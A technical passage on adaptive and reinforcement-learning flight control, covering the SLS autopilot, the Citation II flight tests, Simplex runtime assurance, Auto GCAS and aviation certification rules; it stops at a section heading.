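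Artemis II launched with four astronauts on 1 April 2026, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Artemis II launch marks new era in lunar exploration* (2026) reports that the rocket completed its ascent as planned. AAC was probably active with the crew aboard, because it had been part of the standard autopilot design since 2012, but neither the design nor the Artemis I data can confirm this or show how far the multipliers moved.

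### Approved by NASA, not by the FAA

NASA has flown SLS, a rocket designed to carry people, with an adaptive law in its main control loop. Adaptive control has therefore been accepted for critical use, although the FAA has not approved it.

However, NASA owns the rocket, sets its requirements and decides whether it is ready to launch, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy an outside regulator under published rules. *Independent Verification and Validation for Artemis I Ascent Integrated Flight Performance Simulation* describes internal scrutiny by NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, which has built its own models of the rocket since 2012 and helped compare the Artemis I flight with predictions.

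The Artemis II core stage also ran for only about eight and a half minutes, and the rocket does not have to meet the one-in-a-billion standard for airliners. NASA could accept AAC more easily because the fixed autopilot was designed to fly the expected mission without it, and the designers kept the option of switching AAC off. An airline that wanted adaptation to rescue a badly damaged aircraft would be asking a regulator to trust the controller exactly when the fixed design no longer works.

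## Online reinforcement learning flown on a transport-category aircraft

The SLS autopilot adjusts one multiplier per axis around a design that already works. By contrast, the controller that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology began flying in November 2022 started every test with no model of the aircraft and no earlier training. It learned during the flight, or "online", through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, scores the results and changes its behavior to improve its score. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) say they believe this was the first automatic flight control system of its kind to fly on a transport-category aircraft.

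The aircraft was a Cessna Citation II, a twin-engine business jet that Delft operates jointly with the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. It is a "CS-25 class" aircraft, meaning it meets the European certification specifications for large airplanes, the counterpart of the American transport-category rules. The controller moved the control surfaces through an experimental fly-by-wire system that also met those specifications. The classification does not cover the learning controller itself, which flew only as an experiment.

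### How the controller learns

The method, incremental approximate dynamic programming (iADP), repeats a short cycle. In pitch it works as follows:

1. Fit a local model. Over a short interval even a complicated aircraft behaves almost linearly, so the controller uses only recent changes: Δ*x*ₜ₊₁ ≈ *F*Δ*x*ₜ + *G*Δδₜ. Here *x* contains the pitch rate and angle of attack, δ is the elevator angle, and Δ marks the change since the previous step. *F* describes how one change leads to the next, and *G* describes how strongly the elevator acts.
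2. Estimate the long-run cost. Each step costs *c*ₜ = *Q*(*q*ₜ − *r*ₜ)² + *R*δₜ², where *q* is the pitch rate and *r* the command. The controller approximates the total future cost by a quadratic, *V*(*X*) = *X*ᵀ*PX*, where *X* combines *x* with the command. It adjusts the matrix *P* to satisfy Bellman's equation, *V*(*X*ₜ) = *c*ₜ + γ*V*(*X*ₜ₊₁), using the local model to predict *X*ₜ₊₁. (Here γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later costs, not a learning rate.)
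3. Compute the elevator change that minimizes this cost: Δδₜ = −(*R* + γ*G*ᵀ*PG*)⁻¹[*R*δₜ₋₁ + γ*G*ᵀ*P*(*X*ₜ + *F*Δ*X*ₜ)].
4. Move the elevator, measure the response and start again.

A version with single numbers in place of matrices shows how the cycle works. The team's usual pitch settings were *Q* = 50, *R* = 1 and γ = 0.4. Suppose the pitch rate is steady at 1 degree per second above the command, the elevator is at zero, *G* is −0.3 and *P* starts at 50. The formula gives an elevator change of 2.14 degrees, which should cut the error to 0.36. The penalty is 50 for the error, 4.6 for the elevator and 2.6 for the discounted future, so *P* rises to 57.1. With that value, the next pass would give a slightly larger elevator change of 2.24 degrees.

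With a discount factor of 0.4, a cost five steps ahead gets only about 1 percent of its full weight, so the "infinite-horizon" cost in the papers covers little more than the next few steps.

Konatala and colleagues don't say how many parameters the controllers learn. Judging by the signals they list, the pitch controller has about 12 (four in *F*, two in *G* and six in *P*), and the roll controller, which also uses yaw rate, sideslip and the rudder, has about 25. The roll controller's total is close to the 23 weights in NASA's F-15 network, although iADP, unlike that network, is an indirect scheme.

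The team chose the method partly because it would be easier to verify than the alternatives. It has few parameters, most of them with a physical meaning, and it learns from little data. A neural network could represent more complicated cost functions but would need more data and computing. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the fixed form of the cost function restricts the control laws the method can find, and that the adaptation is only as good as the local model.

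### Clearing the controller for flight

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team wrote 15 requirements and tested 11 of them. The other four concerned turbulence, the size and speed of the response, handling qualities and fault tolerance. Not testing fault tolerance is a serious omission, because recovery from failures is the main reason for building such a controller.

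Most of the verification used a detailed simulation of the Citation. At 2,000 meters and speeds of 85, 95 and 105 meters per second, the controller tracked less accurately at lower speeds, so the team made *Q* depend on dynamic pressure. This is a form of gain scheduling, applied to the quantity the controller minimizes instead of to its gains.

To improve robustness, the engineers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines its best candidates, to search for the errors in the aircraft model that would make tracking worst. They then retuned *Q* against that worst case. The search allowed errors of up to 10 percent in the effect of the controls, 5 percent in the resistance to pitching and 5 centimeters in the fore-and-aft center of gravity. These are reasonable uncertainties for an intact airplane, but the failures described in earlier sections removed half or more of a control's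 effect.

In *Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control for the Cessna Citation II(PH-LAB)*, Konatala, van Kampen and Looye (2021) found in simulation that sensor noise and delayed readings degraded the controller. Filtering helped with the noise, but they advised dealing with the delays before any flight test. After the flights, the team still listed both problems as needing investigation, and it lacked accurate sensor models for studying them on the ground.

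The flight software ran 1,000 times a second, so each step had to finish within a millisecond. The update of *P* took longer than that, so it ran 20 times a second. Engineers had planned to connect the software to a real-time simulation of the aircraft, but no suitable model was available, so they went straight from desktop simulation to ground tests in the Citation. They used the ground tests to check the computing load and whether each command moved its control surface in the right direction. They then cleared the controller in stages in flight, first fitting the local model without using it, then adding the cost estimate, and finally closing the loop.

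The papers describe mostly procedural safeguards. The controller flew one axis at a time while the other surfaces stayed at trim, and it followed automatic commands instead of a pilot's. Flight test cards, which set out each test in advance, kept the crew coordinated. One laptop engaged, disengaged and reset the controller. Another compared the aircraft's measured motion with the local model's prediction, so an engineer could intervene if the two diverged. Konatala and colleagues describe no automatic limiter like the F-15's, and they mention limits on the size and speed of the commands only as possible additions. They also do not explain how the pilots themselves could disconnect the controller.

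### Thirty-six trials

The team compared two ways of learning, starting from scratch in every trial. In sequential learning, the controller fitted the local model, froze it, learned *P*, froze that too, and then flew the test commands. In continuous learning, all three processes ran together after about the first 20 seconds.

| Campaign | Learning | Axis | Trials | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
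| November 2022 and August 2023 | Sequential | Pitch | 7 | 2 |
| November 2022 and August 2023 | Sequential | Roll | 3 | 3 |
| August 2023 | Continuous | Pitch | 3 | 0 |
| August 2023 | Continuous | Roll | 8 | 0 |
| December 2023, flaps and gear fixed | Continuous | Roll | 9 | 0 |
| December 2023, flaps or gear moved during the trial | Continuous | Roll | 6 | 2 |

The team judged success leniently. It counted several oscillatory responses as successes and reported tracking through plots and phrases such as "decent tracking", with no numerical limit on the error. The commands were also gentle. Judging by the plots, they reached at most about 2 degrees per second in pitch and 5 in roll.

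The first successful pitch trial lasted 100 seconds. For the first 20 seconds, the elevator moved through preset steps that provided persistent excitation, with no controller correcting the aircraft's motion. The controller then flew practice commands for 40 seconds, updating *P* only in the last five seconds. For the final 40 seconds, it followed the test commands with every parameter frozen. The trial shows that the computer could design a working controller in flight, but not that the controller could keep learning during the test.

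Both pitch failures came from a wrong sign in *G*. In the worked example, an estimate of +0.3 instead of −0.3 would move the elevator 2.14 degrees the wrong way and increase the error from 1 to 1.64. In flight, the learned model had frozen with the wrong sign, and an abnormal elevator command took the aircraft out of its normal flight condition. The ground checks of command direction could not have detected the wrong sign, because it came from data collected in the air.

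The controller's settings help explain such a mistake. With the pitch controller's forgetting factor of 0.99593, a measurement loses half its weight in the model after 170 steps, or 0.17 seconds. The angle-of-attack reading arrives about 0.1 seconds late. The controller was therefore estimating the elevator's effect from a fraction of a second of noisy data in which the measured response lagged the elevator's movement. Konatala and colleagues suggest fitting the model less often or penalizing estimates with the wrong sign. A penalty would protect an intact aircraft, but it would push the controller toward the wrong estimate if damage had reversed a control's effect.

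Roll was harder because the Citation, like many aircraft, slowly banks further if nobody corrects it. In one trial, the opening test inputs left the aircraft far from level flight before the controller could take over. When the engineers shortened the learning phases to avoid this, the parameters froze before they had converged.

Continuous learning removed the need to choose when to freeze, and all 11 of the August trials that used it succeeded. The estimates of *G* were still erratic, but the controller kept the aircraft under control. The comparison is somewhat biased toward continuous learning, because by then the team had revised its test inputs and gained experience from ten earlier trials.

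Responses in simulation and flight looked similar in a comparison of continuous learning. Trials in the same configuration also gave similar results in August and December. These results are encouraging for repeatability, but agreement on an ordinary run doesn't mean the simulation would have predicted the wrong signs.

### Changing the aircraft while it learns

To test adaptation without damaging the airplane, the pilots lowered the landing gear or extended the flaps, which changes the airflow over the wing. In August they did this before engaging the controller, which then learned each configuration from scratch. It kept control in all of them, although its response oscillated with the flaps fully extended to 40 degrees. The learned matrix *P* differed most between that configuration and normal flight, which suggests that the control law had adjusted to the aircraft, but this comparison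 included only one trial of each altered configuration.

The December flights were a better test because the configuration changed while the controller was running. The controller worked when the pilots lowered and raised the gear, and in all three trials in which they extended the flaps to 15 degrees and retracted them. It failed in two further trials, in which they continued to 40 degrees. It had worked at 40 degrees when it could learn that configuration from the start, so the transition was probably the problem. Sudden failures also cause transitions, usually less orderly ones.

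Konatala and colleagues present one of the 15-degree trials as validating the requirement for adaptability and do not explain the two failures. The 2024 journal article by Konatala, Milz and colleagues, *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, covers only the first 21 trials, which include neither failure.

The papers also report no flights of a conventional controller on the same tasks. This matters for the Citation because the aircraft behaves almost linearly over much of its flight range, so an ordinary fixed controller might have followed the same gentle commands equally well. *Experimental Flight Testing of a Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Autopilot for Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2022), which concerns adaptive control without reinforcement learning, does compare its autopilot with a fixed-gain one.

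To serve as a rescue system, the controller would also have to start working sooner, without first needing 20 seconds of test inputs. Learning throughout a normal flight would avoid that delay, but the controller would then need continual small control movements to keep its model accurate, and it would have to behave safely for hours, whereas the longest published plots cover less than two minutes.

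### Flight tests and simulations since 2024

The December 2023 trials appear to be the most recent flights of online reinforcement learning on a crewed aircraft. Delft's later work on the Citation has been in simulation. Teirlinck and van Kampen combined a neural network trained before flight with a second one that keeps learning. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026) continued this approach in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* likewise reports only simulations, in which the vehicle's angle of attack had to follow a smooth 10-degree swing every ten seconds.

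Small drones have flown outdoors with reinforcement learning, but a controller can adjust its gains in flight without learning in flight. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Prediction of PID Controller Gains for Quadrotor UAVs* (2025), a program apparently trained before takeoff adjusted a quadrotor's gains in response to disturbances and outperformed manual tuning. The controller in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the current disturbance from past motion and motor commands, then responds as it learned to do in prior training.

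The satellite controller in *LeLaR* (2025) was trained entirely on the ground and flew as a frozen model. Its developers call it the first AI-based attitude controller demonstrated in orbit.

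## The Simplex architecture and runtime assurance

During the Citation flights, an engineer watched a laptop for signs that the learned model no longer matched the aircraft. Runtime assurance gives that job to a verified program, which can also override the controller. The F-15's floating limiter did this job with settings that NASA tuned for each simulated failure. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues had developed a more general design, the Simplex architecture, whose safety argument doesn't depend on what the unverified component has learned.

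### Safe upgrades for industrial software

Simplex was originally meant to let factories and military systems replace control software while it was running, and had nothing to do with learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had improved yield and quality in a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the improvement because the last change to the code had shut down the whole process.

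Running the same program on several computers and following the majority does not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the new program, however good it is, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new program makes the system fail. Sha and colleagues instead let the programs give different outputs, as long as each kept the plant within its safety limits. They compare this to an airliner's oxygen masks, which work differently from a pressurized cabin but also keep the passengers alive.

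A Simplex system has four parts:

- The unverified controller normally runs the plant. It may be new, complicated or still learning.
- The backup controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- The monitor checks the state of the plant and, in some designs, the command that the unverified controller proposes.
- The switching rule determines when the backup takes over and when it hands control back.

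The switching rule depends on the recovery region, the set of states from which engineers have proved that the backup controller keeps the system safe. The backup must take over while the system is still inside this region.

In the 1995 design, a trusted safety unit could handle all of the unverified software's communication with the outside, so that no command could bypass the check. A version with three computers let one control the plant while the other two monitored it. If the controlling computer broke the safety rules, the others removed it within twice the longest sampling period. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They invited audiences to insert bugs into its control software while it ran, and they report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

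Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the paper's main claim that reliability depends less on having many different versions of a program than on having one simple, reliable core. Some aircraft already apply this principle by having a guidance system certified only to Level C steer an autopilot certified to Level A.

### A worked example with one state

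Suppose an unstable plant follows d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u*, and its actuator limits the command *u* to between −1 and 1. If *x* is positive, the strongest correction is *u* = −1, which gives d*x*/d*t* = *x* − 1. This rate is negative when *x* is below 1, so *x* returns to zero. If *x* is above 1, the rate is positive and *x* keeps growing whatever the controller does. The same limit applies when *x* is negative, so the backup controller can recover the plant only while |*x*| is below 1.

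The monitor cannot wait until |*x*| reaches 1, because it acts only at intervals. The worst the learning controller can do in an interval of *T* seconds is to push outward at full strength, which takes a positive *x* to

(*x* + 1)e^*T* − 1.

This stays below 1 only if *x* starts below 2e^(−*T*) − 1. At each check, the monitor must therefore hand control to the backup if |*x*| has reached that threshold:

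| Time between checks | Switching threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.98 |
| 0.1 s | 0.81 |
| 0.2 s | 0.64 |
| 0.5 s | 0.21 |
| ln 2, or about 0.69 s | 0 |

If the monitor checks the plant only every ln 2 seconds, the learning controller could take it from rest to the edge of the recovery region between two checks, so that controller can never safely be given control.

This calculation does not use the learning controller's weights. The actuator limit applies to every command, whether it comes from a well-trained network, a badly trained one or a broken computer, so the weights can change in flight without invalidating the argument. To establish this one property, engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the model of the plant, but they don't have to test combinations of flight condition and learned parameters.

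The last of these can be difficult. If the real plant obeys d*x*/d*t* = 2*x* + *u*, the backup can recover it only below 0.5, and a monitor that switches at 0.81 acts too late. Disturbances also shrink the recovery region. If gusts can change d*x*/d*t* by up to 0.2 in either direction, it ends at 0.8. With checks every 0.1 seconds, the switching threshold falls to 0.61.

### Computing the recovery region

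Few plants are simple enough to solve by hand. One general method uses a Lyapunov function, as the earlier stability proofs did, but applies it to the backup controller, whose parameters are fixed. Suppose the backup applies *u* = −2*x*, limited to ±1, and let *V* = *x*²/2. When |*x*| is below 0.5, the command stays within its limits and *V* changes at the rate −*x*². When |*x*| is between 0.5 and 1, the command saturates and *V* changes at the rate −|*x*|(1 − |*x*|), which is still negative. *V* therefore falls everywhere in the region |*x*| < 1 except at zero, where the plant is at rest.

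An engineer who analyzed only the unsaturated part would certify the region up to 0.5. That would be safe, but a monitor acting every 0.1 seconds would have to switch to the backup at 0.36 instead of 0.81, and the learning controller would lose more than half its range. With two or more state variables, engineers often use a quadratic function *x*ᵀ*Px*, and the states where it stays below a chosen constant form an ellipse or ellipsoid. The true recovery region usually has some other shape, so even the largest ellipse that fits inside it leaves out states from which the backup could recover.

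Reachability analysis can add some of the lost states back to the recovery region. It calculates where a set of starting states could go under the backup controller. In the example, the target is |*x*| ≤ 0.5, which engineers have already certified. Every state in the cell from 0.6 to 0.8 reaches the target within 0.92 seconds, so that cell belongs to the recovery region. The cell from 0.95 to 1.05 fails because states in its upper half diverge. The computer splits the cell and checks the pieces, eventually certifying the one from 0.95 to 0.975, which takes three seconds to reach the target.

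Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They first find an ellipse by contraction analysis, which tests whether neighboring trajectories move closer together. Then they add cells from which the backup provably reaches the ellipse without breaking the safety limit.

Reachability has its own source of excess caution, called the wrapping effect. The computer represents each set by an easy-to-store shape, such as a box. If the set turns or bends, the box must grow to contain it, and the next step starts from the larger box. Smaller cells reduce the effect but take longer to compute, so Jäger and colleagues did the computation before deployment, which took about 100 minutes for each backup controller on a laptop.

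### Switching, filtering and blending

A switch replaces the unverified command entirely, while a safety filter changes it as little as possible. Suppose the example plant is at *x* = 0.9, the monitor acts every 0.1 seconds and the learning controller proposes *u* = 0.5. The simple switching rule would already have brought in the backup, which commands −1. A filter calculates the largest command that keeps *x* from passing 1 before the next check:

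*u* = (1 − *x*e^0.1) / (e^0.1 − 1).

At *x* = 0.9 the largest permitted command is 0.05, so the filter passes on 0.05 instead of the proposed 0.5. If the learning controller had proposed −0.8, the filter would have passed it on unchanged. The largest permitted command falls from +1 at *x* = 0.81 to −0.47 at 0.95 and −1 at the edge. A real filter would keep the system short of the edge, because any gust there would make recovery impossible.

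Many filters use control barrier functions, which measure how far the state is from the boundary and limit how fast that distance may shrink. Such a filter interferes less than a switch, but it usually has to solve an optimization problem in every control cycle. Jäger and colleagues point out that for some plants engineers cannot guarantee that the solver will finish in time or find a solution at all. Small fluctuations near the boundary can also turn the constraint rapidly on and off, and this chattering wears out actuators.

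Blending the two controllers gives smoother commands, but the blend may be unsafe even if the backup is safe. At *x* = 0.9, if the learning controller commands +1 and the backup commands −1, an equal blend is zero, and the unstable plant drifts outward.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same principle to a human pilot. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

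According to Edwards Air Force Base, the system continually predicts the aircraft's trajectory and compares it with a profile of the terrain. As soon as the predicted trajectory touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The pilot can cancel the maneuver at any time, and a disoriented pilot can also start a recovery manually.

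By a rough calculation, an F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 meters per second loses 125 meters of height for every second it takes to roll upright, and a steady 5 g pull then takes roughly another 210 meters to level out. The system has to start the recovery with at least that much height left. Starting much earlier would interfere with strafing runs and other low-level missions, which Edwards notes the designers had to avoid. The system works without an explanation of why the aircraft is diving, just as a runtime monitor works without an explanation of the learning controller's weights.

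Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one series of flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. The system entered service in 2014. Air Force Reserve Command credited it early on with saving four pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) later counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. That total is several years old, so it is best read as a minimum.

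More air forces are installing the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports plans for the Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers, and Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin will supply it for Israel's F-16s. After an F-16V disappeared off Taiwan in January 2026, Taiwan's defense minister promised that the 139 F-16s still without the system would have it by 2027. Chin's *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (2026) quotes Taiwanese officials on the difficulty of adding a digital system to aircraft whose basic design is analog.

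Auto GCAS is good evidence that an automatic override can work in service without making an aircraft unusable. It is weaker evidence that such an override could supervise an adaptive controller, because its recovery maneuver depends on the aircraft still responding normally.

The standards body ASTM International published a general version of this arrangement as F3269. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more broadly. In the standard's design, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions surround a "complex function" that engineers cannot fully verify by conventional means. The standard gives developers a common design, but a regulator still has to decide how much credit to give the monitor.

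### Retraining after an intervention

A basic Simplex system does not learn from its interventions, so the monitor has to override the unverified controller each time it repeats a mistake. Neural Simplex adds a module that retrains a neural controller after an override. The backup controller runs the plant during retraining, which penalizes commands that would take the plant out of its recovery region. The network gets control back once the plant is safely inside that region.

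The F-15's floating limiter, by contrast, paused learning while it restricted the network's commands. A network can learn properly from an override only if its training data distinguish the command it proposed from the one that reached the plant.

Retraining neither weakens nor strengthens the safety guarantee, because the guarantee does not depend on the network's weights. If the monitor raises false alarms, though, the network may learn to avoid harmless states, and training on a few interventions could worsen its performance elsewhere.

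*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) applies a related idea to self-driving cars. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, used a conventional laser-based detector to catch obstacles that the car's neural networks missed, but it could respond only by bringing the car to a full stop. In the new design, the safety layer first reports which limit the learned layer's proposed action would break and requests another action. It overrides the learned layer only if the new proposal also fails the check.

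Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, focus on the computer that runs the controller. Neural networks usually run on large operating systems such as Linux, where delays vary and attackers have many ways in. Their design puts the network in one isolated section of a chip and the monitor, backup, sensors and actuators in another. If the network misses a deadline, the backup takes over. They tested the design on a pendulum and a small rover, and report that the backup prevented failures caused by the learned component. They also suggest using the design to train a neural controller directly on a physical machine.

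### A robot with a one-meter limit

Jäger and colleagues tested their recovery regions on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within a meter of its path. They used two backup controllers, one that could recover from a wider range of positions and one that drove faster. The recoverable positions depend on how sharply the path bends, so the computer stored a separate region for each range of curvature. While the robot was driving, the computer used only the states that were safe for every curvature the robot might meet during a recovery.

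The monitor predicted where the proposed command would take the robot and switched to a backup if none of the stored regions covered that position. The team tested the monitor by reversing the unverified controller's steering. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one 0.05-second step ahead was enough. The largest deviation over four sets of 1,000 runs was 0.982 meters.

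On the real robot, the same one-step prediction let it stray more than 11 meters. The table gives the largest deviation across three circular paths:

| Prediction | Wider-region backup | Faster backup | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

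The equations left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration. Unmodeled dynamics like these undermined the early adaptive controllers, but here they invalidated a guarantee about the backup. Predicting further ahead made the monitor switch sooner, which left a margin for the missing effects. However, the team found the 15-step setting by experiment, so the original proof does not show that it is enough on other surfaces or at other speeds.

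Adding a second backup did not always help. With a ten-step prediction, the system stayed within the limit when it had either backup alone, but exceeded it in 3 of 43 interventions when it had both. Jäger and colleagues attribute the violations to direct switches to the faster backup during a recovery.

The system then supervised a neural network that had learned before the test to imitate a human driver. With a 12-step prediction, the robot completed three runs of an outdoor course and never strayed more than 0.41 meters. Apart from activations at the start and end of the course, the monitor intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. Its calculations took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control cycle, which is encouraging for use on small computers. However, three runs with a frozen network are limited evidence of how often the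 monitor would need to override a network that was still learning.

### Conditions the guarantee depends on

A monitor can act only on hazards it can measure. In the worked example, a sensor that reads 0.3 too low would show 0.8 when the true value was 1.1, and the monitor would leave the learning controller running even though the plant was already unrecoverable. Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a terrain map, so an obstacle missing from the map would not trigger a recovery.

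Perception Simplex states this limit. Its conventional detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance *x* only if the obstacle is at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 meters, the guarantee at 30 meters covers obstacles at least half a meter high. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 meters per second squared could travel at up to 58 kilometers per hour and still stop in time for these obstacles, but it might not detect a lower one until it was too close to stop.

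A hazard that depends on what a scene means is even harder to measure. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for robots and vehicles that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data. The monitor would work from an explicit list of objects and their relationships. Zheng and colleagues warn that perception errors carry over into that list, so the monitor should not treat it as certain.

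The monitor and the controller may also fail together. Bansal and colleagues let their safety layer use the learned layer's lane detection, a practice that certification standards normally prohibit. They treat lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output, but both may read the same sensors. An obstacle could get past both layers if the learned detector missed it and the lane detector placed it outside the car's path. If each detector fails once in a thousand encounters and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million encounters. If half of each detector's failures come from fog that always affects both, both fail together at least once in 2,000. Separating the software, as Nesti and colleagues do, does not remove a shared sensor fault or an error in the plant model used for both the monitor and the backup.

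Nuisance switching is less dramatic, but it can make a safe system useless. Suppose the monitor in the worked example switches to the backup at 0.81 and hands control back at 0.4. The gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis, prevents rapid chattering. A badly trained controller that always pushes outward would still cross the gap in about a quarter of a second, and the backup would take at least 1.1 seconds to bring the plant back. The plant would swing back and forth indefinitely without breaking its safety limit. Nesti and colleagues also warn that alternating between two controllers can itself cause instability. Jäger and colleagues address this by returning control only inside the certified ellipse.

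Damage can shrink the recovery region without any sign. If the actuator in the example loses 80 percent of its effect, the backup can recover the plant only while |*x*| is below 0.2. A monitor that still uses the old threshold of 0.81 would let the plant go far outside this region before switching. Engineers could design the monitor for any actuator strength between 20 and 100 percent, but it would then have to switch at 0.086, leaving the learning controller about a tenth of its former range even on a healthy plant. Storing separate regions for different kinds of damage would avoid this restriction but would have the same problem as gain scheduling for damage.

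Sometimes there is no safe backup. A delivery robot can usually stop, but a car that stops on a highway may cause a collision, and an airplane has to keep flying. If an aircraft has lost so much of its tail that the fixed controller cannot fly it, the recovery region is empty and the monitor has no safe controller to switch to. Runtime assurance is therefore better suited to a learning controller that improves the performance of a healthy aircraft than to one meant to rescue a badly damaged aircraft.

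## What certification rules say about systems that keep learning

A runtime monitor can support a safety argument that doesn't depend on what a network has learned, but an airline can use that argument only if a regulator accepts it. In 2008 Jacklin reviewed the American software standard to identify where an adaptive controller would have trouble meeting it. American and European aviation regulators have since written guidance on machine learning, nearly all of it for frozen models. Medical device law in the United States and the European Union's AI Act do let some systems change after approval if the developer planned the changes in advance.

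### Six items out of twenty-five

Jacklin worked from DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C. He condensed it into 25 items that a developer must supply, and asked whether adaptation makes each one harder. For 19 of them he answered no. A team produces source code, design standards, problem reports and configuration records for an adaptive controller much as it would for any other. He put the safety assessment in this group too, although he expected it to become more complex. The other six were harder:

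| Item | What adaptation makes difficult |
|---|---|
| Performance requirements | Gain and phase margins have no fixed meaning in a loop whose gains keep changing |
| Software requirements | Designers must state what successful adaptation is, and whether the controller adapts all the time or only when the pilot turns it on |
| Verification plan | The plan must show that learning reaches correct values quickly enough, and no accepted procedure does this |
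| Test cases | Several sets of weights may be correct, or none, so a test may have no single right answer |
| Life-cycle data | Engineers tune by trial and error and seldom record the attempts that failed |
| Plan for Software Aspects of Certification | This plan, which the developer agrees with the FAA, depends on the other five and has no approved precedent |

Some developers thought that existing methods were enough. Jacklin and colleagues had already accepted one of the developers' arguments in 2005, crediting it to Santhanam. The argument is that adaptive software is deterministic, because the same inputs and starting conditions always produce the same behavior. Jacklin also accepts that a developer can write all the required documents, but he objects that DO-178B gives no measure of whether a verification plan is good enough. The FAA and the designated engineering representative who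 works out the certification process with it have to make that judgment, and neither has an approved adaptive controller for comparison.

Determinism also helps less than it seems to, because the starting conditions vary. A controller may have to restart in flight after a computer reboot, or start learning when the pilot switches it on, and it then begins from whatever state the aircraft is in.

Learning also complicates redundancy. DO-178B favors two programs that compute the same answer by different methods, so that comparing their outputs reveals a fault. In the earlier cruise example, one program might learn the correct weights while the other learned 0 and 3. Their outputs would match in steady flight but would be 4 and 0 when the pilot maneuvered. The comparison would then indicate a fault even though both programs had run as designed.

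### Proofs, test counts and two ways out

Jacklin doubted that Lyapunov proofs would ever provide the assurance that certification needs. Officials may not understand them, damage may change the aircraft model they depend on, and they put no limit on how long learning takes. They also have no equivalent of a gain margin, so an official who accepts the proof still doesn't know how close the aircraft is to instability. The basic proof for the one-gain controller applies equally at gains of 3 and 16, but once the neglected lags are included, the loop can tolerate almost no extra delay at a gain of 16.

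Exhaustive simulation works only for very small designs. With five values per parameter, 125 runs would cover the three multipliers of the SLS autopilot at one flight condition, but the 23 weights of the F-15 network would need about 12 quadrillion. At a thousand runs a second, that would take roughly 380,000 years.

Jacklin still expected simulation to supply much of the evidence. DO-178B allows credit for it, and severe damage, such as the loss of a wing, can't reasonably be tested on a real airliner. The developer would have to prove that the simulation was accurate enough, much as it must qualify the software tools it relies on. Jacklin also suggested testing learning algorithms on contrived aircraft models with one known solution, to check whether the algorithms found it. This test reveals little about networks with more weights than they need, because they have many solutions.

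He saw two ways to close the remaining gap. One is to narrow the adaptive controller's job so that its requirements are specific enough to test, as NASA later did with SLS. The other is to monitor the controller in service, for example by measuring its stability margin in flight. NASA's Dryden center had developed a way to do this for the X-38, a prototype crew return vehicle. The method added small movements to the elevator and rudder commands and computed the margins from the response. The results agreed well with a simulation.

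Jacklin also considered letting the pilot decide whether to switch on the adaptive controller. An autopilot on Cirrus light aircraft had a button that leveled the wings, even from 75 degrees of bank and 50 degrees of pitch, and its makers certified it as a pilot's tool. Jacklin thought an adaptive controller used the same way might qualify for a less demanding safety category. That seems optimistic for a rescue system, because a controller that moves the elevator of a damaged airplane can cause a crash even if the pilot switched it on.

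### The record since 2008

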